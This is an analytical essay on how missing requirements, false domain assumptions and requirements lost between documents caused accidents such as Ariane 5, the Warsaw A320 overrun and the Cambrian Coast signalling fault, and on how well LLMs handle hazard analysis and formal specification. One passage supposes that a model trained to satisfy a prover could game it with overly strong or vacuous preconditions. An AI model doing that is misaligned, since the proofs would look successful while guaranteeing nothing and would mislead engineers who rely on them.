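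The institute treated 28 patients using the faulty method before the physicists found the problem in March 2001. By the time the experts visited two months later, eight had died, at least five of them probably from radiation. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, a follow-up involving the Pan American Health Organization, covers a wider group of 56 patients whose treatment times the program had calculated for partly blocked beams, and finds that only 11 of them received acceptable treatment.

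Auditors tested the program in February 2001, while the overdoses were going on. They used an open beam, a wedge filter and a single block, and the measured doses were within 2.1% of the prescribed ones. They didn't know about the new way of entering blocks because nobody had written it down. The institute also double-checked patients' charts, but accepted the computer's output without checking it.

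The IAEA team tested the program's behaviour, so its report doesn't establish whether the developer's specification omitted double loops or the code violated it. An omission seems more likely, because the user instructions suggest that nobody had decided whether the program should reject such an outline or calculate it correctly.

A formal specification could have helped here. If its author writes a precondition that an outline must not loop around twice, the program can't be verified without a proof that every outline passed to the routine satisfies it. In practice, the programmer then has to check what the user enters. But the author has to think of double loops, or define a valid outline strictly enough to exclude them.

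### Translating a text and adding to it

If an engineer asked an LLM to translate Airbus's requirement about a runaway value into a formula, even a perfect translation would not constrain what the aircraft does during spikes, because the English requirement doesn't either. A high translation score is therefore no evidence that a model will detect missing requirements.

Proposing what a text lacks is a different task, and there is less evidence on it. The most careful recent experiment, *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026), tested a slightly easier task. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models judged the quality of each requirement in two sets of engineering requirements. One set had 13 requirements for a robotic arm-like mechanism on the International Space Station. Experts had already identified the problems, using criteria from a professional body for systems engineers.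 The experiment included 100 independent runs.

The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound items. If 20 of 100 judgements concerned real problems, the model would find about nine of them and raise about nine false alarms, so about half of its warnings would be wrong. The models almost always missed requirements that were unnecessary or incorrect. Newer models weren't consistently better than older ones, so the next release may not solve the problem. This experiment can't rule out that a model that judges existing sentences poorly might be better at suggesting new ones.

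### Hazard analysis with LLMs

Engineers usually look for missing safety requirements through hazard analysis. They work out what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what the system must do to prevent it. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for AI models built from 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers carried out for real automotive projects. Every case involves the same failure, in which the car produces drive force that nobody asked for. The model receives the failure and a driving situation, including speed, road layout and weather. It must describe the resulting danger, say who is at risk and then rate the risk.

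The nine models identified who was at risk nearly perfectly, and Wu and colleagues call the models' hazard narratives plausible. But on a scale from 0 to 1, no model scored above 0.20 for reproducing the experts' chain of cause and effect in the given situation. The models often omitted details that made the situation dangerous. They also did badly at assigning the risk class that determines which safety requirements the car needs. The best score was 0.26 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common classes equally.

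When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the models dismissed 41% of genuine safety cases as needing only ordinary quality control, up from 15%. Each dismissal could leave a car without a safety requirement it needs.

The comparison with people is incomplete in both experiments because the experts' answers are the standard and no second group of experts took the same test. Wu and colleagues report that two engineers reviewing each case agreed about 90% of the time before a third settled their differences, but the engineers were checking existing answers, which is easier than producing them from scratch.

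Several other groups have tried LLMs on systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), STPA assumes that most accidents in software-intensive systems come from unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them, then goes through every command a controller can give. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or too short. The analyst turns each unsafe case into a constraint on the system, which is a new requirement.

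This is tedious for people and looks ideal for a language model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gave LLMs that six-part checklist and found them effective at working through it systematically. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report high accuracy on analyses of real systems. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the first finding is a judgement about a worked example, and the second relies on analyses that engineers had already built, which can't show whether a model would find a hazard those engineers had missed.

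Any score based on a reference answer can penalize a model for valid requirements that the reference omits. *LLM assisted web application functional requirements generation* (2025) had four LLMs write requirements for a canteen management system, then compared them with a reference specification. It classified requirements that weren't in the reference as either redundant or irrelevant/incorrect, so a valid requirement that the reference's author had forgotten would presumably have counted against the model.

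More computation can fix some of the unreliability. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) asks a model to extract a system's components up to four times and uses further independent queries to remove false items without discarding correct ones. An ordinary program then combines the components with every possible unsafe action. The program won't skip a combination, but it can't include a component that the document never mentions. Repetition also creates a record-keeping problem. When the tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* analysed itself, the hazards included unlogged model calls and instructions that changed between runs.

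An STPA table would probably have added little for Qantas 72, because Airbus's safety assessment already had essentially the relevant entry, a nose-down command at a normal angle of attack caused by false sensor data. A good AI model would very probably produce that entry too. The assessment was missing the route from one faulty unit to the command, which depends on the algorithm's timers.

For Panama, an LLM's general suggestion would be that the beam could stay on too long because the calculated time is wrong. That would have been enough, because the natural safeguard is to calculate each patient's time independently before the first treatment, as the IAEA recommends, and this doesn't require anyone to foresee double loops. General suggestions from an LLM are therefore most valuable when a general safeguard exists, or when a model checker can search for specific ways to violate the general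 requirement.

### Famous accidents as test questions

There is a good case that LLMs will reduce the number of missing requirements. They are trained on far more accident reports than any engineer has read, and they can compare a new design with all of them for very little money. ATSB cites research showing that safety checklists help people find design problems, but the guides and checklists it sampled didn't specifically mention repeated spikes, which its own report now does. A model trained on that report could usefully recall it when reviewing the next sensor filter, and flag the case where a second spike arrives just as a hold expires.

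Recall makes it hard to test how well the model would do on a hazard without a precedent, like the one Airbus faced in 1991. If a researcher shows a model the A330 algorithm and asks what is missing, the figure of 1.2 seconds practically identifies the accident. Panama is also widely known, and Naumchev and colleagues list it next to Ariane 5 among software disasters caused by requirements problems. The researcher couldn't tell from a correct answer alone whether the model had analyzed either case or remembered it.

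One way to tell whether a model is following the logic or merely recognising the story is to disguise the case and test it in pairs. The A330 filter could become three pressure gauges in a chemical plant with a seven-second hold. One version would keep the gap, and the other would close it by comparing the first reading after the hold with the median. A model that follows the logic should report the gap only in the version that has it, while one that recognises the story will tend to report it in both. The versions without the gap also provide a false-alarm rate, which a collection of accidents can't provide because something is wrong in every case.

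Deleting requirements from a finished document takes less work, but the test is probably too easy. Other requirements may still refer to the deleted one, and a person has already thought of it. A project that is unpublished and still in development would provide a more convincing test. The model would list its proposed requirements, and researchers would seal the list until testing and operation had shown what was missing. The Mars rover tests described earlier produced 38 reports of needs that nobody had stated. If a model had predicted 19 of them, the 95% interval would run from 35% to 65%, so a precise answer would take several projects.

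SAFARI comes closest to a test for missing requirements because its cases were private, although they are now public and newer models may train on them. But it tells the model what has failed, which such a test would have to leave out. Experienced engineers should get the same documents and time as the model, and both should be limited to a fixed number of suggestions, since a list of a thousand hazards will contain some right answers by luck. The judges would also need to be strict about detail, because "handle faulty sensor data" arguably covers Qantas 72, yet Airbus thought it had done that.

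## False assumptions about the physical world and its operators

A false assumption about the world can cause a failure even when the specification covers the relevant behaviour. When an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993, its braking devices followed their specification. The designers had specified when the devices should work, but they were wrong about the state an aircraft is in just after it lands. A proof that W, S ⊢ R can't catch this kind of error because it assumes that W, the set of assumptions about the world, is true.

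### The Warsaw overrun

Lufthansa Flight 2904 arrived from Frankfurt on 14 September 1993 with 70 people on board. It left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died.

Besides wheel brakes, an A320 has ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, and thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards. Either could be disastrous in flight, so the aircraft keeps them locked until its sensors indicate a landing. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the reversers deploy only if both main landing-gear struts carry at least 6,300 kg. The spoilers extend under the same condition, or if the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots. For the reversers, the argument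 looks like this:

- R: whenever the aircraft is on the runway and the crew has selected reverse, the reversers deploy.
- S: the reversers deploy when the crew has selected reverse and both strut switches are on, and at no other time.
- W: whenever the aircraft is on the runway, each main strut carries at least 6,300 kg; a strut's switch comes on whenever the strut carries that much.

Suppose the aircraft is on the runway and the crew has selected reverse. By W, both switches are on. By S, the reversers deploy, as R requires. The deduction is sound, and a computer could check it in an instant. The flight recorder shows what happened in Warsaw:

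| Time | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear lands and its switch comes on |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew selects full reverse |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear's switch comes on |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers reach full extension |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Engines reach full reverse thrust |
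| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

For nine seconds the aircraft was on the runway with too little weight on its left strut. S held throughout, because it requires the reversers to stay locked in exactly this situation. W was false, so R failed. (Strictly, the reversers were late by five seconds, since the crew selected them four seconds after the first contact.)

The spoilers' alternative condition, a wheel speed of 72 knots, didn't help because the wheels reached that speed only about four seconds after the left switch came on. The tyres had probably been sliding on a film of water from the start. Both conditions needed the wheels to press firmly on the runway, so neither was a reliable backup for the other.

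Speed explains most of the delay. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and Lufthansa's manual allowed crews to add up to 20 knots to their approach speed when windshear was reported. The crew did so, and banked slightly to the right against a crosswind, which brought the right wheels down first. Lift varies with the square of airspeed. If the wings were carrying the aircraft's whole 58,900 kg at first contact, at an airspeed of 151.5 knots, they would still have carried about 81% of it at 136 knots, when the left switch came on. That leaves roughly 11,400 kg on the wheels, close to the 12,600 kg that the two struts needed together. This estimate ignores the nose wheel and the change in the aircraft's pitch, but it fits the commission's finding that the struts couldn't compress enough until the aircraft had slowed to about that speed. The spoilers, which are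 meant to remove this lift, couldn't extend until about a fifth of it had gone.

The delay may well account for the overrun. The commission calculated that the aircraft needed about 310 m more runway to stop. At the average deceleration it measured, starting the same braking nine seconds earlier would have saved about 430 m. This estimate is generous because the crew hadn't yet selected reverse at first contact and the brakes might have gripped less well at a higher speed.

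The commission nevertheless gives the crew's decisions as the cause and lists the aircraft's design among the factors that affected their actions. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, against a limit of 10, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The tower's last wind report implied a headwind of about 9 knots, but the cockpit displays showed the true wind. One could therefore defend W by narrowing it to say that each strut carries 6,300 kg whenever the crew lands within the manual's limits. But R would then hold only for those landings, and crews that come in too fast need the spoilers most.

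Airbus already had the information it needed to find the problem. It knew the strut threshold and how lift depends on speed, and its own manual allowed an extra 15 knots in windshear. The commission doesn't describe how Airbus validated the threshold, but the landing-distance tables in Lufthansa's manual have the same omission. They correct for icing, pressure altitude and automatic landing, but not for the extra speed that the manual itself permits.

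Lowering the threshold would make it harder to meet a second requirement that the lock presumably serves, that the reversers never deploy in the air. This requirement relies on the converse assumption, that whenever both struts carry 6,300 kg, the aircraft is on the ground. Raising the threshold makes this assumption safer and the first one less safe. The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override, which would transfer the decision to the pilots and add an assumption about their judgement.

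### Ariane 5's first flight

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its maiden flight on 4 June 1996. Two identical units measured its movements, running software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that one routine aligned each unit before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Arianes, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature.

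The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the value overflowed. The backup unit shut down, followed by the active one in the next 72-millisecond cycle. The main computer interpreted diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

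Engineers deliberately relied on the false assumption that the horizontal value would stay within range. They had found seven variables that could overflow but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They had concluded that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements and specification, so the supplier couldn't have found the conflict in its own specification. Only the partners who had both the trajectory and a say in that decision could have known.

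The overflow led to the loss of the rocket because of a second false assumption. The specification required the units to shut down after any software exception, on the assumption that exceptions come from random hardware faults, which would rarely affect both units at once. But both units ran identical software on nearly identical inputs, so a software error in one would also occur in the other.

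Engineers had two good chances to discover the problem. Tests of the unit on its own followed its specification, which didn't include the trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight included it but used software stand-ins for the two units. Engineers had planned to use the real electronics but decided against it in 1992. The board accepts their technical reasons but criticises the assumption that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. Furniss puts that earlier use at 57 successful launches. Having 57 successes in a row makes a failure rate above about 5% unlikely on similar flights, but they aren't evidence about a flight with a different trajectory.

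ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as possible and realistic input data. It also recommends that no sensor stop sending its best available data. This second change would protect a rocket even if everyone still believed the false assumption about horizontal velocity, because the requirement would no longer depend on that assumption.

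### The pilots in Boeing's safety assessment

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed all 346 people on board, involved false assumptions about people as well as equipment. A function called MCAS was designed to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. It worked in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and it acted on a high reading from either of two sensors. In effect, the design assumed that a high reading from one sensor meant a high angle. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the difference reached 59°.

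In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), America's accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined how Boeing had judged this hazard. The report was published before either accident investigation had finished, and deals mostly with assumptions about pilots. Boeing assumed that a crew would readily recognise an unwanted MCAS command, counter it with the normal controls, re-trim immediately to relieve the force on the control column, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser (the movable tail surface that MCAS adjusts). Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", the second-mildest of four categories, and that rating determined how much protection the design needed.

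Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating the sensor fault that could make MCAS move it. A false sensor reading also sets off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The accident crews therefore had several problems to solve at once, instead of the one the simulator pilots had. MCAS also started again five seconds after each correction if the reading was still high, and on the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times in six minutes.

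Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had reason to doubt the assumption. A 1996 FAA report had warned that secondary alerts could make it hard for crews to identify the primary failure. A 2002 joint FAA and industry study said there was no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. The Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had the same sensor fault and landed safely, but according to the NTSB, its crew still needed several corrections and three checklists. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, and then switched it off for good when the problem returned.

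After the first crash, the FAA told pilots to switch the trim off and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew apparently did switch it off, but the aircraft was so badly out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The recorder data suggest that someone later switched the trim back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The instruction was in the flight manual, but its assumption that pilots would leave the trim off was false.

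Some false beliefs may be impossible to discover in time. Prokop reports that this was true of about 20% of the original 47 NASA incidents, mainly because engineers had studied the physics without fully understanding it or because the situation was very unusual. But in all four accidents here, someone on the project had most of the relevant facts and lacked a reason to consider two of them together, such as a strut threshold and a windshear procedure.

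### Where the 49% figure comes from

Naumchev and colleagues report that in one aerospace project, 49% of requirements errors were due to incorrect facts about the problem world. They credit their list of examples to a 2009 textbook by van Lamsweerde, and for this figure they cite a 2001 book on requirements management by Hooks and Farry. The figure may originally come from *Evaluation of a Software Requirements Document by Analysis of Change Data* (Basili and Weiss, 1981), which would make it more than 40 years old. The title and date fit, but this is unconfirmed.

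Naumchev and colleagues repeat the figure without naming the project, giving the number of errors or defining an incorrect fact. If the total was 100 errors, the 95% interval would run from 39% to 59%. How the errors were counted matters more than the sample size, though. If the count comes from changes to a requirements document, it favours errors that readers can find, and a false sentence is much easier to find than a missing one. Many of the incorrect facts could also be minor, such as a wrong signal range that a hardware engineer corrects the same week. The figure is therefore a reason to take false assumptions seriously, but not to rank them above missing requirements.

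### Why strong preconditions make proofs easy

A formal specification can record assumptions as preconditions. A precondition is stronger if it allows fewer inputs. For a routine that converts a number x into a 16-bit integer, like the one on Ariane 5, there are several possibilities:

| Precondition | Does the proof succeed? | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| None | No, because a large x overflows | Nothing |
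| x is between −32,768 and 32,767 | Yes | A correct result for every x that fits |
| x is between 0 and 1,000 | Yes | A correct result for a small part of that range |
| x is both positive and negative | Yes | Nothing, because no such x exists |

A proof that works with a weak precondition also works with a stronger one, which leaves fewer cases to cover, but the reverse isn't always true. Anyone stuck on a proof can therefore exclude difficult inputs until the proof succeeds. The prover reports success in the last row just as in the second.

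Inside a program, there is some protection against unjustified assumptions. In the scheme that Naumchev and colleagues use, the calling code must satisfy a routine's precondition, so if the precondition is too strong, the proof of the calling code will usually fail. An "assume" statement creates no such obligation, because it only gives the prover another fact to use. The difference matters at the edge of the software, where values arrive from sensors and people and there is no calling code to verify. An unjustified precondition deep in the program tends to move outwards from caller to caller until it becomes an assumption about the world, which no proof can test.

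Ariane 5 shows this. The second row of the table is a good precondition for the conversion routine. Verifying the code that calls the routine would require proving that the horizontal value fits, and that proof would depend on a limit on the rocket's horizontal velocity. An engineer would have to state that limit as a fact about the trajectory. If the engineer used Ariane 4's limit, the proof would succeed, but the rocket would still be lost.

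People who write formal specifications also simplify the world. The landing-gear model that Naumchev and colleagues verify has an instruction that puts the gear directly into the retracted position. They accept this in a model but note that real landing gear may not work that way. Their model also covers only normal operation, with no failures. Their prover found a significant error in an earlier published treatment of the same example, because that error was a conflict between written statements. It could not detect the idealised gear in this way, since that conflicts only with real landing gear.

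### Assumptions that an LLM might add

Suppose an LLM has to write the preconditions for the sentence "After landing, the reversers shall deploy when the pilot selects them". The text supports "the pilot has selected reverse" and "the aircraft has landed". "Both struts carry at least 6,300 kg" is too strong because it excludes some landed aircraft, and "the runway is dry" has no basis in the text.

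A solver can help sort these by finding a state where the text's condition and the model's version disagree. For the strut condition, it would find an aircraft that has landed with a lightly loaded left strut, which is what happened in Warsaw. This works only if the specification represents landing and strut load separately. A model could just as easily define "landed" to mean that both switches are on, as much real software does. R would then follow from S alone, the domain assumption would no longer appear in the document, and the solver would find no disagreement.

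A model may be right to add an assumption that the text doesn't justify, because most of W is usually unwritten. If the zoo's description of its turnstile doesn't say that nobody can push a locked barrier, the model should add that assumption, because the proof fails without it. A test that marked every addition as an invention would penalise some of the most useful things a model can do. The specification's reviewer needs to know which assumptions the model added and whether each one is true. Checking whether an assumption is true may require a measurement or a call to the landing-gear supplier.

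The LLM experiments described earlier provide only indirect evidence here. Shefa and colleagues found that models almost always missed incorrect requirements, and a false domain assumption can be as well written as a true one. In the car hazard analyses of Wu and colleagues, models often left out the details that made a driving situation dangerous, which are similar in kind to a wet runway. But neither group asked a model to write domain assumptions, so neither result shows how often such assumptions would be justified, too strong or invented.

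Without such a count, predictions have to rest on how people train and use the models. The most likely error is probably an assumption that is almost always true, such as that sensor readings are valid, that equipment responds at once or that operators follow the procedure. Such assumptions appear throughout the code and textbooks that models learn from, and they make proofs shorter. Training that rewards a model whenever the prover accepts its work would also encourage them, unless something else penalises strong preconditions. Bizarre assumptions are less worrying because a reviewer is more likely to notice them.

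LLMs could also make false assumptions easier to catch. Many solvers can report which assumptions a proof used. An engineer could have a model propose everything that must be true of the world for R to follow from S, use the solver to discard whatever the proof doesn't need, and send the remaining list to people who know the equipment. For the A320, that list would include the claim that a landed aircraft has 6,300 kg on each strut, which a pilot who had landed fast in a crosswind might well have disputed.

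### Reused specifications and learned patterns

LLMs also reuse what worked elsewhere, so their errors may partly resemble the Ariane 5 failure. In both cases, an assumption can be carried into a new project without the reasons that once justified it, and its past success makes people less inclined to question it. The board presumed that the Ariane 5 team kept the alignment feature because it seemed unwise to change software that had worked well.

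A false assumption may be harder to find in an AI-written specification than it was in Ariane 5's software. That software came from a single earlier system, Ariane 4, so an engineer could have listed the differences between the two rockets, and the trajectory would have been near the top of the list. A model's assumption about a sensor may come from thousands of unrelated programs, which leaves no single earlier system to compare with the new one. The Ariane assumption had also been correct for Ariane 4, whereas a pattern common in training data may never have been checked against real equipment. Investigators could later reconstruct the Ariane partners' decision. A model can produce a justification on request, but it may not be the real reason for the assumption.

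Teams reuse old specifications partly because rewriting them is expensive. A model has an advantage here because it can derive new assumptions for each project very cheaply, if it has the right information. It wouldn't have had that information on Ariane 5, because the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the requirements.

The 737 MAX is a closer match. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots in hazard assessments of flight controls on all its aircraft models. These assumptions came from general guidance, not from a particular earlier aircraft, and sounded reasonable for almost any failure. An LLM that writes "the operator responds promptly to the alarm" is making much the same kind of assumption. Boeing's assumptions were at least in public documents, so the NTSB could ask the FAA to revise the guidance for every manufacturer. No such document exists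 for the assumptions an LLM tends to make, and many companies may use the same LLM.

A project can create its own record of assumptions by requiring the model to list each one with its source and the range over which it holds. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted a similar rule for human engineers, requiring them to declare the operating limits of every mission-critical device. One line stating the largest horizontal velocity the alignment routine could handle would have let someone compare that limit with Ariane 5's trajectory.

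## Requirements lost between documents

A written limit on horizontal velocity would have helped Ariane 5 only if it had reached someone who also knew the rocket's trajectory. In a flow-down loss, one team understands a need, but it is lost before it reaches the next team.

### The Cambrian Coast line

The Cambrian Coast line in Wales has no trackside signals. A computer called the radio block centre radios each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits, and equipment on the train displays the limit and supervises the speed. On the morning of 20 October 2017, seven temporary speed limits were missing from those messages. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2019), describes four trains that ran without them. One went through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. The restriction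 was there to give people at a level crossing time to see a train coming, and at 80 km/h they had less than four seconds of warning for every 10 they would have had at 30 km/h. No accident resulted. That train was the fourth of the day, and its driver was the first to report the fault.

The block centre had restarted itself the evening before, as it did 10 to 12 times a year in situations its programmers hadn't foreseen. It kept permanent speed limits, but not temporary ones, in memory that survives a restart. A second computer, the GEST server, held a copy of the temporary limits and should have sent them again after each restart. Signallers then had to compare the limits on their screen with a printed list and, if they matched, click a button to let trains run.

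That evening the two matched, but the server had sent nothing. The screen was showing the list from before the restart.

The server's program had several threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. One exchanged data with the block centre, another exchanged data with the signallers' screen, and the "Operation" thread carried data between those two. RAIB's reconstruction goes like this:

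1. At some point after 27 September, an entry in the server's database probably became corrupted, so that two records of the same restriction no longer had the same identity.
2. A server read the database as it took over from its twin. The Operation thread couldn't match the two records and stopped. An error message appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works.
3. Trains still received the right limits, because the block centre had them in memory.
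4. The restart on 19 October wiped that memory. With the Operation thread stopped, no restrictions went to the block centre and no news of their absence went to the screen. The screen received updates only when something changed, so it kept the old list, with green flags to show that every restriction was in force.

Automatic checks tested the data links on either side of the Operation thread every half second and found both working, but nothing monitored the thread itself. The corruption is only "probable" because staff deleted the database while restoring the service. However, stopping the thread in the laboratory reproduced the failure, and none of the other faults the engineers tried did so.

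### A need that no document stated

European standards required the block centre to reach safety integrity level 4, the strictest of four levels, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The GEST server met only level 2. Ansaldo STS, the supplier, relied on the signallers' visual check to make up the difference.

That can work only if the screen is right when the upload fails. Suppose that one upload in 10,000 fails and that the screen is wrong one time in 1,000. If the two faults are independent, they occur together once in 10 million restarts. If a single fault causes both, as the stopped thread did, the check gives no protection against that fault. The check therefore needed a data path separate from the upload.

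The project's documents came close to this need several times:

| Document | Relevant content | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Displayed data must always agree with the server's records and with data from the block centre | Independence implied but not stated |
| System requirements | Three requirements to keep the display up to date from the block centre's messages | No separate data path |
| Software requirements | Items derived from two of those three | No counterpart to the third, and no separate data path |
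| Validation test 27 | Tests of the terminal's interface | No test of whether the display stays right when software fails |
| Safety report | An argument based on a French project | No mention that the French design might change |

Comparing the system and software requirements line by line would have shown that the software requirements left out one system requirement, which was that the radio block centre (RBC) sends all its restrictions in cycles and the display updates from them. This omission probably mattered little, because the software requirements still required the server and screen to "constantly display the current field status as sent by the RBC". RAIB notes the missing requirement but puts more emphasis on the separate data path, which was in neither document.

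Whether this counts as a flow-down loss depends on what people at Ansaldo STS knew. Its engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain wrote the software. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably didn't know the paths had to be separate. If the engineers in France did know, the requirement was lost between the two teams. If they had never thought about it, the requirement was missing from the start. RAIB couldn't establish why the hazard analysis had overlooked the shared thread, so the case may be a mix of the two.

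A formal version of the surviving requirement could have exposed the problem. Ignoring short delays, it would be, for every restriction:

□(shown_as_loaded → held_by_block_centre)

On 19 October the left side was true and the right side false, so the system violated a written requirement. But a proof would have caught this only if it covered a stopped thread. If an engineer models the server as three threads that always run, the proof succeeds. If the model allows any one thread to stop, a model checker has only three cases to try, and it finds a counterexample when the Operation thread stops. A proof about the code itself would depend on the contents of the database, because the thread keeps running only if every record has a partner. An engineer in a hurry could add that condition as an "assume" statement, and the proof would succeed again.

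### Test 27 and the French safety case

Ansaldo STS traced the hazard log's requirement for a consistent display to a validation test, number 27. In a traceability table, the requirement's row would have looked complete. RAIB found nothing in the test that would show that the display stayed consistent, or that signallers would get an alert if the software failed. Ansaldo STS also had no record of a theoretical analysis of whether one failed thread could defeat the requirement.

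The Cambrian safety case, the written argument that the system was safe enough to use, had a different weakness, because much of it rested on documents for an unfinished design. They came from a similar GEST system that Ansaldo STS was developing for a high-speed line in eastern France. Signallers there had no GEST terminal, so after every restart they would have needed maintenance staff at another site to check the restrictions for them. To avoid this, the French project moved the restrictions into memory that survives a restart. That also removed the danger of a failed upload, though that wasn't the reason for the change.

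The Cambrian safety report stated that the French product met its safety requirements but did not mention that the design was still open. The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, queried the lack of a full assessment of the French version. It accepted a review by the French railway instead and closed the query before the French line opened.

News of the French change might not have helped by itself, because Ansaldo STS wrongly believed that the signallers' check already covered the risk. It could have made the same change in Wales even after the line opened, but it told RAIB that, because of the check, it hadn't considered this necessary. Hitachi, which took over Ansaldo STS, eventually made the change. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from the rail regulator, reports that the new version has been in use since May 2022.

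### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a simpler case, because the need appeared in one document but not the next. The spacecraft disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. Its software had to switch off the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, which it detected with a sensor in each of the lander's three legs. Engineers knew these sensors could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up.

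JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the review board's report from March 2000, shows the system and software requirements side by side. One sentence in the system requirements required the software to start reading the sensors early, to keep the processor's workload constant. The next sentence barred it from using the readings until the lander was 12 metres (later 40 metres) above the ground. The software requirements left out that restriction but kept the rest of the passage. The testers worked from the software requirements, so nobody tested the restriction.

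The program read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. In tests, false signals lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds, many of them long enough to give two positive readings. The program never cleared the record. At 40 metres, about a minute after the legs unfolded, it would have checked that the sensor was no longer stuck on, found the old record and shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board found the evidence for this probable cause compelling, but no flight data confirm it.

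Keeping the lost sentence might not have saved the lander. The sentence didn't mention false signals from the legs, and a programmer could argue that the software only stored the early data and didn't "use" it until 40 metres. JPL says only that the omission may have led the designers to miss the problem. Still, a test of that sentence could have revealed the fault. An engineer found it after the loss, while testing the next lander. He or she pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines later cut out.

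### Translating spacecraft requirements into logic

Even a perfect LLM translation of the lander's software requirements would have produced formulas that permitted the crash. LLMs are also still some way from perfect translation, at least in published experiments on real spacecraft documents. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested AeroReq2LTL, a tool that translates requirements into linear temporal logic (LTL), on a 38-page document containing 79 requirements for satellite software that finds the Sun and turns the satellite towards it.

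The tool first extracts the requirement paragraphs and the interface tables, which list each variable's name, type and range. It builds a data dictionary from the tables and uses it to translate "the sun is detected" into flagSP = TRUE. The researchers had already filled the dictionary with terms from eight older software packages, and aerospace engineers had corrected the entries by hand. Some variables are easy to confuse, such as flagSP and flagSPS.

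An LLM then rewrites each requirement to fit a template with slots for the operating mode, the condition, the component, the timing and the action. The timing slot is compulsory, so the model must fill it in even if the original sentence gives no timing. Finally, a rule-based program turns the completed template into a formula.

One requirement concerns a navigation computer that loses the signal from BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. If the signal is unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds in inertial navigation mode, the computer must switch immediately to the star tracker. The tool produces

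□(subMode = INM ∧ flagBD = FALSE ∧ deTCount > 12.8 → flagSTS = TRUE)

An older tool, NL2SPEC, produced a formula of the form □(a ∧ b → ◇c). The formula omits the 12.8 seconds, and ◇ allows the switch to come at any later time.

The researchers compared the output with formulas written by experts, who found that 76 of the 79 requirements could be put into temporal logic and that the other three were too general. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, AeroReq2LTL translated 67 of the 76 correctly and nine incorrectly. It also wrote formulas for the three that were too general. Its precision, the share of its formulas that were correct, was 85% (67 of 79). Its recall, the share of translatable requirements that received a correct formula, was 88% (67 of 76), with a 95% interval of 79% to 94%.

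| Method, all with GPT-4o | Correct, out of 76 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to the model | 27 | 35% | 36% |
| NL2LTL, an IBM tool | 37 | 49% | 49% |
| NL2SPEC | 46 | 61% | 61% |
| AeroReq2LTL without templates | 41 | 52% | 54% |
| AeroReq2LTL without the dictionary | 53 | 69% | 70% |
| AeroReq2LTL | 67 | 85% | 88% |

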